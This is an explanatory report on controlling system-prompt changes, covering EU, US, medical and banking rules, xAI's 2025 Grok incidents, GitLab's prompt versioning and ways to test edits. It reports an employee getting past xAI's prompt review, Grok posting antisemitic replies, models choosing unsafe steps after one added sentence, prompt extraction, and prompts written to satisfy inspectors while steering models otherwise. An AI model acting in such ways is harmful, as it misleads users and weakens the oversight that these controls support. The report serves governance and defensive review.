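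Testing a prompt change on a few people first may not postpone these duties. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. Providers routinely run A/B tests on live users, and CERRE finds it uncertain how the exemption applies to these tests. The Act offers a separate, regulated route for real-world tests of high-risk systems. A company that wants to send 5% of job applicants through a new ranking prompt should settle the legal question before the trial, because those applicants can lose an interview.

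### Oversight, procedures and monitoring

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are running. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, those people must be able to, among other things, spot anomalies and stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For example, a recruiter who questions a strange ranking is exercising this kind of oversight. Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve changes to the system, such as a new prompt.

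The European Commission's *Article 17*, on quality management, requires providers of high-risk systems to have written procedures for managing modifications, testing and keeping records. They must also set out which managers and staff are responsible for each of these. Smaller companies can do this on a smaller scale. The article doesn't mention prompts or require a named person to approve each edit. But a provider would find it hard to defend procedures that let anyone change the prompt in a settings panel without leaving a record. The law therefore implies some control over every prompt change in a high-risk system, but the provider decides who approves what.

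The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use, and to check that the system still complies. The aim, according to the Act's definitions, is to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. The article sets no threshold for human intervention, so providers have to choose their own statistical triggers. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties apply.

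Compliance with the EU AI Act can depend on a system's prompt. Since 2 December 2026, a date set in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, the Act has banned AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems built for this purpose, as well as systems for which such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result and whose provider lacks adequate safeguards. The preamble to the Digital Omnibus lists "safe prompt design" and "runtime prompt guardrails" among the possible safeguards. An employee who deletes a protective line from an image generator's prompt may therefore remove part of what keeps the product legal. The law doesn't require an approval step for that edit, but this risk gives the company a strong reason to add one.

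### Change control in US security standards

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy measures that federal agencies use to protect their computer systems. One entry, "configuration change control", describes a review process much like the ones in the previous section. The organisation decides which types of change need control. Someone examines each proposed change of those types for its effects on security and privacy, and approves or rejects it. The organisation records the decision, carries out approved changes and keeps the records. NIST includes this measure in its standard selections for systems whose failure would do moderate or severe harm, but not for low-impact ones.

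Whether a prompt edit needs approval therefore depends on the organisation's own list. An agency has to review every edit if it classes the prompt as configuration, like the software's other settings, but not if it classes the prompt as content, like the text of a help page. Configuration fits better because the prompt determines how the system behaves, but an agency should write "system prompts, tool descriptions and templates" into the list rather than leave it to interpretation. Even then, the required review covers only security and privacy, so the invented retailer's mistake about faulty goods could easily pass.

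NIST is preparing "overlays" that adapt its SP 800-53 catalogue of controls to AI. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* records that the project was renamed on 20 October 2026, after an executive order told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST plans overlays for assistants built on language models, single agents and groups of agents, and these may cover configuration settings. The latest text on the project's page is a January 2026 outline about predictive AI, such as systems that score or classify. An agency that runs a chat assistant still has to decide for itself how change control applies to prompts.

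### Planned changes in medicine and banking

Banks and medical device manufacturers had to control frequent software changes long before they used language models. In the US, a manufacturer may need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to make a significant change to a device. Since December 2022, the law has allowed manufacturers to seek approval for some changes in advance through a "predetermined change control plan". The plan describes the planned changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application if it follows the agreed method. The ordinary rules apply to any other change.

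The same approach would work for prompts. Suppose a company sells a device that drafts summaries of medical scans. Its plan could allow edits that shorten the summaries, provided the new version misses no more urgent findings than the old one on a fixed set of scans. An edit that told the device to recommend treatments would fall outside the plan. Because the company sets the test before anyone has a particular edit to defend, an edit's author has less chance to play down the risk than if each edit were judged separately.

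According to CERRE, European guidance for medical devices gives examples of significant and non-significant software changes and includes a decision flowchart. CERRE recommends similar lists for the AI Act. A company could write such a list for its own prompts in an afternoon.

But agreeing changes in advance can miss effects on other systems, as another of CERRE's examples shows. A hospital uses one AI system to estimate each patient's risk before surgery, and a second to warn ward staff when a patient gets worse. The second sets its alarm thresholds partly from the first one's score. The maker of the risk score releases an update that improves accuracy for elderly patients and falls within its declared plan. The warning system may now perform worse, although nobody has changed it. The same can happen in any pipeline where one prompt's output feeds the next. Article 72 of the AI Act partly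 addresses this by requiring monitoring to examine interactions with other AI systems where relevant.

In banking, guidance that the Federal Reserve and another US regulator issued in 2011 shaped how banks control the models they use for lending and risk. It called for validation, a check by people independent of the model's developers, before use and again after a material change. It also called for strict control of the model's code, so that only approved people could change it and every change was recorded. This combination would suit prompts well, because it records every edit but reserves the more laborious independent check for material changes. However, the guidance defined a model as a method that produces quantitative estimates. A system that scores loan applications fits this definition, but a chat assistant that explains overdraft fees may not.

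The AI Act also relies on rules that banks already follow. Under Article 17, a financial institution that follows EU financial law on internal governance satisfies most of the quality-management duty, including the part about managing modifications. It still has to meet the Act's own requirements on risk management, monitoring and reporting serious incidents. A European bank that uses AI for credit scoring will therefore find many of the rules for prompt changes in its existing governance procedures.

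### System prompts as evidence

Other rules address the text of the prompt itself. Neumann and colleagues searched for official documents on system-level instructions and found only eight. The one that addresses changes most directly comes from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, which is testing language models for judging bids for government contracts and has committed to change controls for models, prompts and data sets. The UK's ethics framework for the public sector tells project teams to document their system prompts. A draft guide from Singapore proposes testing how system prompts affect behaviour, for example whether they cause an application to block harmless requests.

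The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary for companies that make these models. For the most advanced models, it requires a specification that sets out the principles the model should follow, how it should rank them, which topics it should refuse, and the system prompt. The company's evaluation teams should receive this specification. Neumann and colleagues found that the Code does not require prompt versions, change logs or a new evaluation when a system prompt changes. It also has no procedure for the further layers that other companies add, such as the invented retailer's prompt.

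That finding is right about prompts, but the Code has a more general rule on changes. Companies that sign it must update a model's safety report when the model's capabilities or uses change materially, and include a changelog with each update. A new system prompt that gave the model powerful tools could trigger this duty. Most prompt edits would not, and the changelog covers the report rather than the prompt.

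Executive Order 14319, signed in July 2025, allows US federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". A vendor may demonstrate neutrality by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documents. In December 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget told agencies how to apply the order. At a minimum, they should obtain summary documents about the model, the system or the data. These summaries rarely include system prompts. Agencies may also request more detail about training, evaluations, the controls that a business adds, and changes by third parties.

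The budget office's memorandum mentions system prompts under every one of these headings except evaluations. Neumann and colleagues conclude that the memorandum implicitly treats reading the prompt as sufficient. The omission supports their conclusion somewhat, but agencies can also ask for tests of bias in the model's outputs, so a careful buyer could compare the prompt with the test results. A clearer gap is that the memorandum doesn't provide for a record of later edits. A vendor could disclose a neutral prompt in January, win the contract and rewrite the prompt in March. An agency that wants to be told about such changes should require it in the contract.

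### What disclosure is worth

Neumann and colleagues warn that rules aimed at prompt text can create a "false sense of control". Such rules assume that a reader can tell from the text what the developer intends and predict what the model will do. The research they reviewed does not reliably support either assumption. For example, a regulator who reads only the prompt could see an instruction to be neutral and not know that the model takes sides in long conversations or when a user phrases a question unusually.

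The review covers claims researchers made between 2022 and 2025, so it can't show how often the models of late 2026 ignore their instructions, though they probably do so less often. Neumann and colleagues argue that better models won't remove the problem, because the prompt would still be only one layer of the system that people use. Their conclusion seems right for legal compliance. The invented retailer's model would mislead customers with faulty kettles by following the rule on store credit.

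*Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) discusses proposals for a US regulator of advanced AI. It argues that a regulator that certifies prompts is certifying what developers intend, and that a company could write its prompt to satisfy the inspector while steering the model by other means, such as further training. Instructions can also be ambiguous. An instruction to be "truth-seeking" might mean that the model should give sources, admit uncertainty, reject false premises or present disputed evidence. A regulator can approve the phrase without choosing between these meanings, but it would have to choose in order to test the model's answers, because a test needs a standard for a good answer.

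The strongest argument for disclosure is that a prompt can reveal things that testing cannot. Lin and colleagues could identify instructions that worked against users because they had the prompts of the products they audited. Test conversations might show that a shop's assistant favours expensive products, but not whether the shop told it to. Neumann and colleagues accept that prompt records have this kind of value. Version histories can show when an instruction changed, who changed it and why, and can expose a gap between a company's public promises and its practice. These records also help explain failures. In 2025 xAI traced false claims by Grok about a "white genocide" to an unauthorised prompt change, and it has since published Grok's prompts.

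Companies object that publishing prompts gives away trade secrets and helps attackers get around safeguards. The security concern has some basis, since prompts can contain details of a system's configuration. But studies in the review report that outsiders often succeed in extracting prompts, so secrecy offers limited protection. Companies can also avoid much of the risk by showing prompts to evaluators or a purchasing agency in confidence.

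A disclosed prompt needs accompanying test results to be useful as evidence of safety. Neumann and colleagues recommend documenting each version, the reasons for changes, the settings in use and the people involved in approval. They also recommend testing across contexts and languages, and repeating the tests after every update to the prompt or the setting in which it runs. For the invented retailer's store-credit rule, the records would include the old and new wording, the legal advice, the operations director's approval and the assistant's answers to questions about faulty goods. An outside auditor could ask the live assistant the same questions and compare the answers.

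## Keeping every change inside the review process

The invented retailer's four levels of approval don't help if a manager can still retype the prompt in a settings panel. The software has to block any prompt that nobody has approved, and someone has to find out quickly if one gets through. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, had trouble with both in 2025, when its chatbot Grok had three public failures. xAI said two of them followed unapproved edits and the third followed a code update that unexpectedly restored old instructions.

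### Six safeguards

| Safeguard | What it does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Single store | The live service takes its prompts from one place only | An old copy survives in the program's code |
| Second person's approval | The store won't release a version until a colleague approves it | An administrator edits the live database directly |
| Separate author and approver | The store rejects approval from the account that wrote the edit | One person has two accounts |
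| Fixed versions | Nobody can alter a version after release, so every correction gets a new number | Staff alter a test version that some customers already see |
| Log | The store records who changed what, when, why and with whose approval | The people who edit prompts can also edit the log |
| Match check | Software compares the instructions the model receives with the approved ones | The software checks the stored file instead of the text sent to the model |

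A prompt registry can be the single store. The retailer can keep its settings panel, as long as "Save" only creates a draft and the right people approve it before it goes live.

An approval has to apply to an exact text. Suppose the returns manager approves the rule about store credit after 30 days, and the author then changes "30" to "14" before release. The store should cancel the approval, because the manager never saw the new number.

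If complaints rise on Tuesday afternoon, the retailer can use the log to find out what changed that morning and which version to restore.

The match check takes more work to build, because no two requests contain the same text. The retailer's template has blanks for the date and the customer's name, so software can't simply compare a whole request with the stored prompt. It could work like this:

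1. With each request, the software records the prompt's version number and the values that filled the blanks.
2. It takes the approved version from the store and fills the blanks with the same values.
3. It compares the result, character by character, with the instructions that the model received.
4. If anything is missing, altered or extra, it alerts whoever is on call.

Help-centre passages, stored notes and the customer's messages differ between conversations, so the software has to label them and leave them out of the comparison. The retailer can't see text that the model's provider adds, so the check covers only the retailer's own layers. It needs no AI model, and a computer can easily run it on all 5,000 conversations a day.

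The software could also restore the approved version automatically when it finds a mismatch. But that would undo any emergency edit made outside the store, perhaps bringing back the advice that a recalled heater is safe. Emergency edits therefore have to go through the store too.

### February and May 2025

xAI lets users read the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok. In February 2025, users found an instruction in it to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, said that an employee had added the line without asking anyone to confirm it, believing it would help, and that xAI removed it once users pointed it out (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*).

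The missing safeguard was a second person's approval, or at least software that required it. Babuschkin's account doesn't make clear whether xAI had a rule that the employee ignored or no rule at all. He said that the employee, who had come from OpenAI, hadn't yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture". A prompt store that rejected unapproved versions would have stopped the edit whether or not the employee knew the company's norms.

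Babuschkin also said the system was working as it should, since the open prompt had let the public catch the mistake. He had a point about openness, but the public could catch the line only after it had begun to affect Grok's answers.

The next failure came on 14 May, when someone changed the prompt for Grok's replies on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* mentions questions about a baseball player's salary, a wrestling match and how many times HBO had renamed its streaming service. The Decoder (2025) gives a picture of a dog as another example.

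Newsday (2025) reports that an xAI employee made the change. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduces, xAI said the edit directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company called the edit unauthorised and said its existing code review process for prompt changes had been "circumvented".

By May, xAI had an approval step, but at least one person could release a prompt without it. VentureBeat noted that the company gave no technical detail on how this happened. The employee might have had direct access to the live system, misused an emergency route or approved the edit alone. Each of these would need a different fix, so outsiders couldn't judge whether the extra checks xAI then promised would fix the actual problem.

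### The old instructions of July 2025

The most serious failure began with a change to code. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's account. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated code that runs before Grok replies on X and feeds into those replies. The update unexpectedly brought back a set of instructions that had been marked as no longer for use. The next day Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

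Engineers searched for the cause by ablation, removing parts of the system to see what changed, and blamed three lines. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and be engaging. xAI said these lines sometimes led Grok to put being engaging ahead of its core values and reinforce hate speech already in a thread.

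In the July incident, engineers made a code change that altered what the model read. This was still a prompt change, because it gave new instructions to a model that people were using. Some accounts describe it as another unauthorised prompt change, but xAI did not describe it that way in its statement.

xAI seems to have lacked two safeguards. A single prompt store would have kept the old instructions out of the live service's reach. Comparing the text sent to the model with the approved prompt would probably have flagged them on the first reply, whereas checking the current prompt file might have found nothing wrong. It is unclear from xAI's account whether anyone reviewed the code update. Even a careful reviewer could have approved it if the instructions it pulled in were stored elsewhere.

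xAI was also slow to stop the damage. It says that it noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July and began investigating immediately. Sixteen hours from 11 p.m. runs to about 3 p.m., so Grok kept posting for at least three hours after the company knew. The team could have switched off the replies or restored the previous version first, and looked for the guilty lines afterwards.

The instructions may not fully explain Grok's behaviour. Willison cites Ian Bicking's objection that a small change to the system prompt can't push other companies' models into racism and Nazism. If so, Grok's underlying model had weak defences. Tighter control of the prompt would have kept the July lines out, but the model would have remained just as easy to push into similar behaviour by other means.

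### What became of xAI's promises

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could review every change. It also promised to add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and to have a team monitor Grok around the clock and respond to bad answers that automated systems missed. The July failure came less than two months later.

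The prompts that xAI had published were incomplete, and this misled Willison. On 10 July he guessed that the cause was a published line that allowed "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. Two days later xAI blamed text that the public had never seen. Willison looked for its line about offending people who are politically correct and did not find it in the history of the published prompts.

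Willison called xAI's manual updating of the repository (the public folder of prompts and their past versions) inadequate and urged the company to update it automatically whenever it deployed a new prompt. Automation would help if it copied the instructions the model actually receives. A script that copied only the main prompt file might also have missed the July lines.

For a while, publication worked better. On 15 July xAI announced fixes for two faults in its new model, Grok 4. When users asked for its surname, it searched the internet and found the "MechaHitler" joke. When they asked what it thought, it sometimes looked up what Musk or xAI had said. The company added lines telling Grok to distrust outside sources about its own identity and to give its own analysis. Willison could read the exact wording in the repository and see that xAI later added three words to one line.

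By September 2026 the repository was badly out of date. xAI's GitHub page listed the repository's last update as 18 November 2025, one day after the date on xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025). The company updated other repositories on the page as late as 10 September 2026. In the meantime xAI had released Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6. These models are unlikely to run on unchanged prompts, since xAI rewrote its prompts repeatedly in a single week of July 2025.

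In July 2026 xAI published the code of Grok Build, its programming assistant, including the system prompts. Willison noted that everything arrived as a single entry with no earlier history. Readers could see the prompts' current wording but not how it had changed.

It is harder to find out what happened to the extra checks. In its *Risk Management Framework*, xAI (2025) names system prompts as a safeguard because they tell Grok to refuse criminal requests and not to deceive users. The framework's list of what the company may publish includes test results and employee surveys, but not prompts. In its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, xAI (2026) still counts system prompts among its safeguards and promises tightly managed access to its systems. That may limit who can edit a prompt, but the document sets out no procedure for reviewing or publishing prompt changes. xAI could have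 such a procedure internally, but it promised the checks publicly, after a public failure, and neither framework gives outsiders a way to confirm them.

The monitoring team didn't prevent a long delay in July. The faulty update went live at 11 p.m., and xAI says it first saw the bad replies the next morning. The team may not have been working yet, or there may have been little to see overnight. The 2026 framework lists automated alerts, complaints on X and reports from employees as ways to detect incidents, but doesn't mention a team on duty at all hours.

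### What outside readers can catch

Few companies let the public read their prompts. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that only two of eight developers, Anthropic and xAI, did so. By April 2026 Willison described Anthropic as the only major lab that published the system prompts of its chat products. In July the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) called Anthropic's openness about its system prompts industry-leading.

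Outside readers are good at spotting an obviously objectionable line, such as the February instruction about Musk and Trump. They are less likely to notice that a harmless-looking line makes the answers worse. Few people who read the retailer's 60-word limit would think of a customer trying to return a faulty kettle. Outside readers also have no duty to check the prompt, and they see a change only after release.

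How a company publishes its prompts affects how much outside readers can do. Anthropic puts its prompts on a web page, and readers have to work out what has changed. Willison had Claude Code split the page into a file for each model and give the files artificial dates, so that GitHub would display the differences between versions. He used this history to write detailed notes on the changes between the Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 prompts. A company that wants outside review could publish the differences itself, with a reason for each.

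Outsiders also have no reliable way to confirm that a published prompt is the live one. They can ask the chatbot to print its instructions several times and compare the results. Willison did this with ChatGPT's study mode, got the same text each time and concluded it was probably real. The method helped less with Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of Grok. After a user reported in July 2025 that the model wouldn't show its prompt, Willison first thought this was deliberate secrecy, then suggested a display fault, and finally said it was impossible to tell.

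A retailer has less reason than xAI to publish its prompts, but it can get much of the benefit by letting everyone in customer support read the live prompt and sending them a short list of each day's changes. They deal with customers whom the assistant has failed, so they may recognise a wrong returns rule faster than an engineer.

### GitLab's prompt versions

GitLab runs a platform where programmers store code and review one another's changes, and it offers an AI assistant called Duo. The company's review process for ordinary code was well defined and largely automated, but staff admitted in a 2024 planning note, *Code Review process for Prompt Engineering*, that engineers had no set steps to follow before merging a prompt into the shared code.

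The note proposed that an engineer draft the prompt, submit it as a change for review, run GitLab's evaluation suite and post the results beside the proposed text. A maintainer, an experienced engineer with the authority to accept changes, would then approve and merge it. The proposal left prompt changes from outside contributors for later.

GitLab's *How do I know if my Duo Chat prompt change makes Chat* gives advice on releasing the change. The engineer tests it locally, which shouldn't take more than a few hours, and puts it behind a feature flag, a switch that turns something on only for chosen users. The engineer then turns it on for one employee's account, which GitLab's daily evaluation run happened to use. If the scores look good, everyone gets the new prompt. The retailer should add a staged rollout after the single-account test, before everyone gets the change.

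GitLab also planned to gather its prompts in one place. *Prompts Migration* (Drozdov, 2024) describes moving them from the company's main application to a separate service, as text files that engineers could edit without upgrading the application. During the move, engineers were to compare the requests sent to the model before and after to make sure they were identical. A permanent match check would make much the same comparison on every request.

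Because prompts shared text, changes to those written for Claude had already broken Duo's chat on models from Mistral, another AI company. Drozdov responded by giving each prompt numbered versions, so that a feature could stay on one version while engineers worked on the next. Fragments that several prompts share get version numbers too. To release a new fragment, an engineer must also release a new version of each prompt that will use it.

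A new version starts as a release candidate, a trial version with a name such as "1.0.1-rc". The software uses a candidate only when an engineer specifies it by name, usually behind a feature flag. An engineer can remove the "rc" only after people have tried the prompt in practice and the team has run evaluations and taken the results into account. Nobody may change the version after the "rc" is removed.

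Engineers may edit a candidate during the trial, even if some customers are already receiving it. Two customers could therefore get different instructions on the same day under the same version name. If the retailer copied this system, it would need to log the full text sent to customers or freeze each candidate before any customer saw it.

Drozdov acknowledges that storing each version as a new file has drawbacks. GitLab's review page can't show what changed since the last version, so a one-word edit looks like an entirely new prompt unless an engineer compares the files with another tool. The design also creates many files. Drozdov suggests either moving the prompts to their own repository, where each version would appear as a change to the same file, or letting engineers alter existing files for small fixes. The separate repository is safer, because even a small fix can reverse an instruction's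 meaning, for example by deleting "not".

GitLab's version numbers show whether an edit is compatible with the software around the prompt. The last number goes up for a compatible fix, and the middle one for an addition that requires no changes elsewhere. The first goes up if the edit would break software that uses the prompt, for example by adding a blank that the software can't fill. The numbers don't measure how much an edit could change the assistant's answers, and the invented retailer's edits show that this can differ greatly from the effect on compatibility.

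| Edit | Version after 1.0.0 | Retailer's review level |
|---|---|---|
| Correct "delivereis" | 1.0.1 | Automatic |
| "Keep every response under 60 words." | 1.0.1 or 1.1.0 | Owner |
| Store credit after 30 days | 1.0.1 or 1.1.0 | Senior |
| Greet customers by name, using a new blank with no default | 2.0.0 | Peer |

The mismatch matters more because of how GitLab delivers updates. Most features request a range of versions, such as any stable version beginning with 1, and automatically receive the newest. Under the same system, the retailer's new refund rule would go live automatically once it became stable, while the friendlier greeting would wait for an engineer to adopt version 2. The retailer should record the review level separately from the version number, and its prompt store should hold back every version until the approvals for that level are complete.

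## Reviewing the wording and individual outputs

While the retailer's prompt store holds an edit for approval, the approver should first read the wording, which takes minutes and can reveal some faults. But the wording doesn't show how the model will respond to it, so the approver also needs to compare answers produced under the old and new prompts.

### What a reader can catch in the text

Contradictions are among the easiest faults to find. Mason (2026), in *Arbiter*, divided the February 2026 system prompt of Claude Code into 56 blocks, looked for pairs that interfered with each other, and found 21 problems, including four direct contradictions. General instructions told the model to "ALWAYS use" a to-do list tool, while the steps for saving code and proposing changes told it never to. In another 13 cases, the prompt stated the same rule in two or three places with slightly different wording.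 These copies do little harm until someone edits one without updating the others.

Mason estimates that simple software could have found 20 of the 21 by comparing what each instruction covers and whether it demands or forbids something. *ConInstruct* (2025) reports that language models, especially proprietary ones, are also good at detecting conflicting instructions. Mason also asked several models to read the prompts of three coding assistants and note anything interesting, which produced 152 items for about 27 cents. Nobody recorded a human verdict on each item, so it is unknown how many were real faults. A model can list suspicious passages for the retailer, but a person should decide which ones matter.

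A reader should also look for text that doesn't belong in a prompt, such as a staff discount code, because customers sometimes get a model to reveal its instructions. Rules that cover more than the author intended are harder to spot. "Never mention other shops" sounds like a rule about competitors, but it could stop the assistant from telling a customer that a parcel is waiting at the newsagent's. When an edit contains "always", "never" or "every", the reader should think of conversations the author didn't have in mind.

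Readers are worse at noticing what a prompt leaves out. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested 60 plausible requirements for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. In 41.1% of cases, models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The figure was 22.9% for requirements that apply only in certain circumstances, such as warning travellers about bad weather. The retailer's missing exception for faulty goods is one such requirement.

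Performance on unstated requirements was also about twice as likely to drop sharply when the model changed. But putting every requirement in the prompt didn't solve the problem, because performance fell by up to 19% as the list grew. The tests used models from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones probably handle long lists better. The retailer can keep a separate list of requirements and test all of them, whether or not the prompt mentions them.

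### Why the text doesn't reveal its effect

An instruction that looks harmful can have almost no effect. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* tested ten false rules on two small models to find ones that cut accuracy on the relevant questions by at least 30 points. Only a rule to round arithmetic results to the nearest ten did so, cutting one model's arithmetic score from 90% to 10%. The models did not follow rules that contradicted basic facts, such as a rule that a week has six days.

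The opposite case is more dangerous. *History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) tested 17 models on 100 short scenarios in which a log showed three harmful steps already taken, such as buying a leaked exam paper and studying from it. Each model then chose the next step from two safe and two unsafe options. With a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never chose an unsafe option. With one added sentence telling them to stay consistent with the strategy in the history, they chose an unsafe option in 91% to 98% of scenarios.

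When the earlier steps were safe, the same sentence left every model's unsafe rate at 8% or lower. A reviewer who tested it only on safe histories would probably have approved it. The experiment was run with the models' step-by-step reasoning turned off where possible, so a deployed assistant might be less susceptible to the sentence. Still, the retailer should be wary of a line such as "Stay consistent with what you have already told the customer", which could make the assistant stand by a wrong answer.

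An edit can also achieve its purpose and damage something else. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) describes a prompt meant to give different kinds of smokers equally complete advice on quitting. It narrowed the gaps between age groups in Grok 4.3's answers, but those answers contained fewer facts in total. Grok 4.3 was the exception among the six models tested. A reviewer should therefore check qualities that the edit doesn't mention, using the model that will run it.

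General advice about wording is also unreliable. *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that being polite to a model sometimes improved its performance and sometimes lowered it.

### How much small changes in wording matter

In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer questions in an exact number of words and varied only the wording of the limit. Software counted the words, so no one had to judge the answers. The results for nine models are below, where N is the required number of words.

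| Instruction | Answers that complied |
|---|---|
| "Answer using exactly N words." | 54.9% |
| "Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words." | 48.2% |
| "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N." | 36.7% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N." | 33.8% |

Human readers would not have predicted how differently models can respond to equivalent wordings. All five people who checked the wordings agreed that "Answer using exactly N words" and "Your answer should have no length other than N words" set the same requirement, but in a test of eleven models, compliance was 12.2 points lower with the second.

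The effect was smaller when the task was easier. When any answer of 8 to 12 words was acceptable, six models complied 89.4% of the time with a positive instruction and 80.6% with an "avoid" version. The "avoid" version did better for answers in JSON, a strict data format, so the retailer can't rely on a rule such as "never phrase instructions negatively". The retailer's limit of 60 words allows a wide range of lengths, so the phrasing will probably matter less than what the assistant leaves out to meet the limit.

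Some measures make models look more fragile than they are. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on groups of ten similar prompts and counted a success only if the model passed all ten. GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original prompts, and its score fell 18.3%, to about 78%, on the stricter measure. But if it had failed each variant independently at the same rate as the original prompts, it would have passed all ten only about 66% of the time. Some variants also changed the task or added a requirement, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of wording alone.

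Rigid scoring can also exaggerate the effect of prompt wording. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. When software scored the answers by a fixed rule, Gemma 2's score on one benchmark ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template. Much of this variation disappeared when another language model judged whether each answer had the right meaning. Even so, when people checked a sample of answers, the 12 templates' answers were all right or all wrong on only 73% of questions.

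Other experiments show the same combination of steady averages and changing answers:

- Rewording the questions put to four systems that interpret pathology images caused no detectable change in accuracy, according to *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026), but 8% to 23% of the answers changed.
- *SecJev* (2026) tested four sizes of a model that makes security decisions. Rewording 1,400 questions lowered accuracy by less than one point at every size, but between 15 and 38 correct answers became wrong.
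- *KairosAgent* (2026), which describes a forecasting system, reports that rephrasing its rules for using tools changed accuracy by at most 1.95 points. It gives only averages, so individual answers may have changed more.

To find the changes that an average hides, a reviewer has to compare the old and new answers to the same question.

### Comparing answers in pairs

A fair comparison requires giving the old and new prompts the same inputs. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a trial of an assistant that helped people reflect on their careers. The team rewrote the prompt between two studies that also had different participants, so differences in the assistant's behaviour could have come from either change. GitLab's *AI Evaluation Guidelines* recommend comparing a new prompt with a baseline and setting versions side by side.

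At the invented retailer, the procedure could work like this:

1. Choose the inputs before seeing any answers from the new prompt. Include questions the edit should affect and questions it shouldn't.
2. Run both prompts on every input with the same model, settings and help-centre passages.
3. Have software remove the version labels and put the two answers in random order.
4. Mark each answer pass or fail, say which is better, and write down the reason.
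5. Group the reasons into types of failure and count them.
6. Reveal the versions and reread every pair in which only one answer failed.

The pass or fail mark is necessary because a reviewer can prefer one of two answers even when both are wrong. The reviewer's reasons show the author what to fix. In *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals*, Husain and Shankar (2025), who teach courses on testing AI products, recommend starting with free notes and grouping them into categories later. Reviewers can also use free notes to record a vague unease, like the one OpenAI's expert testers felt about a ChatGPT update in 2025.

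Here are invented results for 100 pairs from a test of the 60-word limit.

| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both answers pass | 85 |
| Both answers fail | 7 |
| Only the new answer fails | 6 |
| Only the old answer fails | 2 |

Failures rise from 9 to 13, which by itself is weak evidence that the new prompt is worse. If the prompts were equally good, at least six of the eight split pairs would still go against the new one about one time in seven. But if five of the six newly failing answers leave out the deadline for returning an item, the reviewer has found a specific fault that the author can fix. The team should also record the problems in the seven pairs where both answers fail, even though the edit didn't cause them.

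Hiding which version each answer came from won't always work. If the edit added a length limit, the shorter answer is usually the new one. The retailer can use a reader who doesn't know what the edit was, or ask a narrower question, such as "Could the customer return the kettle using only this answer?"

Longer conversations are another difficulty because customers respond to what the assistant has just said. If the new prompt changes the second answer, the customer's recorded third message may no longer make sense. The retailer can avoid this by comparing only the next answer at a chosen point in a real conversation. To test a whole conversation, it can have a second model play the customer, which Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends for assistants that talk to people.

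Anthropic also distinguishes between what an assistant says and the result of its work. If the assistant says it has issued a refund, the reviewer needs to check the payment record. These tests should use a copy of the retailer's systems, or every trial run could pay out real money.

One run per input may not be enough, because answers vary between runs. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time has a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. The retailer could run each of its refund questions three times and read any answer that differs in substance.

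### How many outputs to read

Suppose a fault affects a share p of all outputs, and a reviewer reads n outputs chosen at random. Each output is free of the fault with probability 1 − p, so all n are free of it with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability that the reviewer sees the fault at least once is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Share of outputs with the fault | Affected conversations a day at the retailer | Chance of seeing it in 30 outputs | In 100 outputs | In 300 outputs | Outputs needed for a 95% chance |
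|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 250 | 79% | 99% | Over 99.9% | 59 |
| 1% | 50 | 26% | 63% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 5 | 3% | 10% | 26% | 2,995 |

If each output takes two minutes to read, 299 outputs take about ten hours and 2,995 take about 100. Ten hours may be reasonable for an edit that lets the assistant issue refunds, but not for a new greeting.

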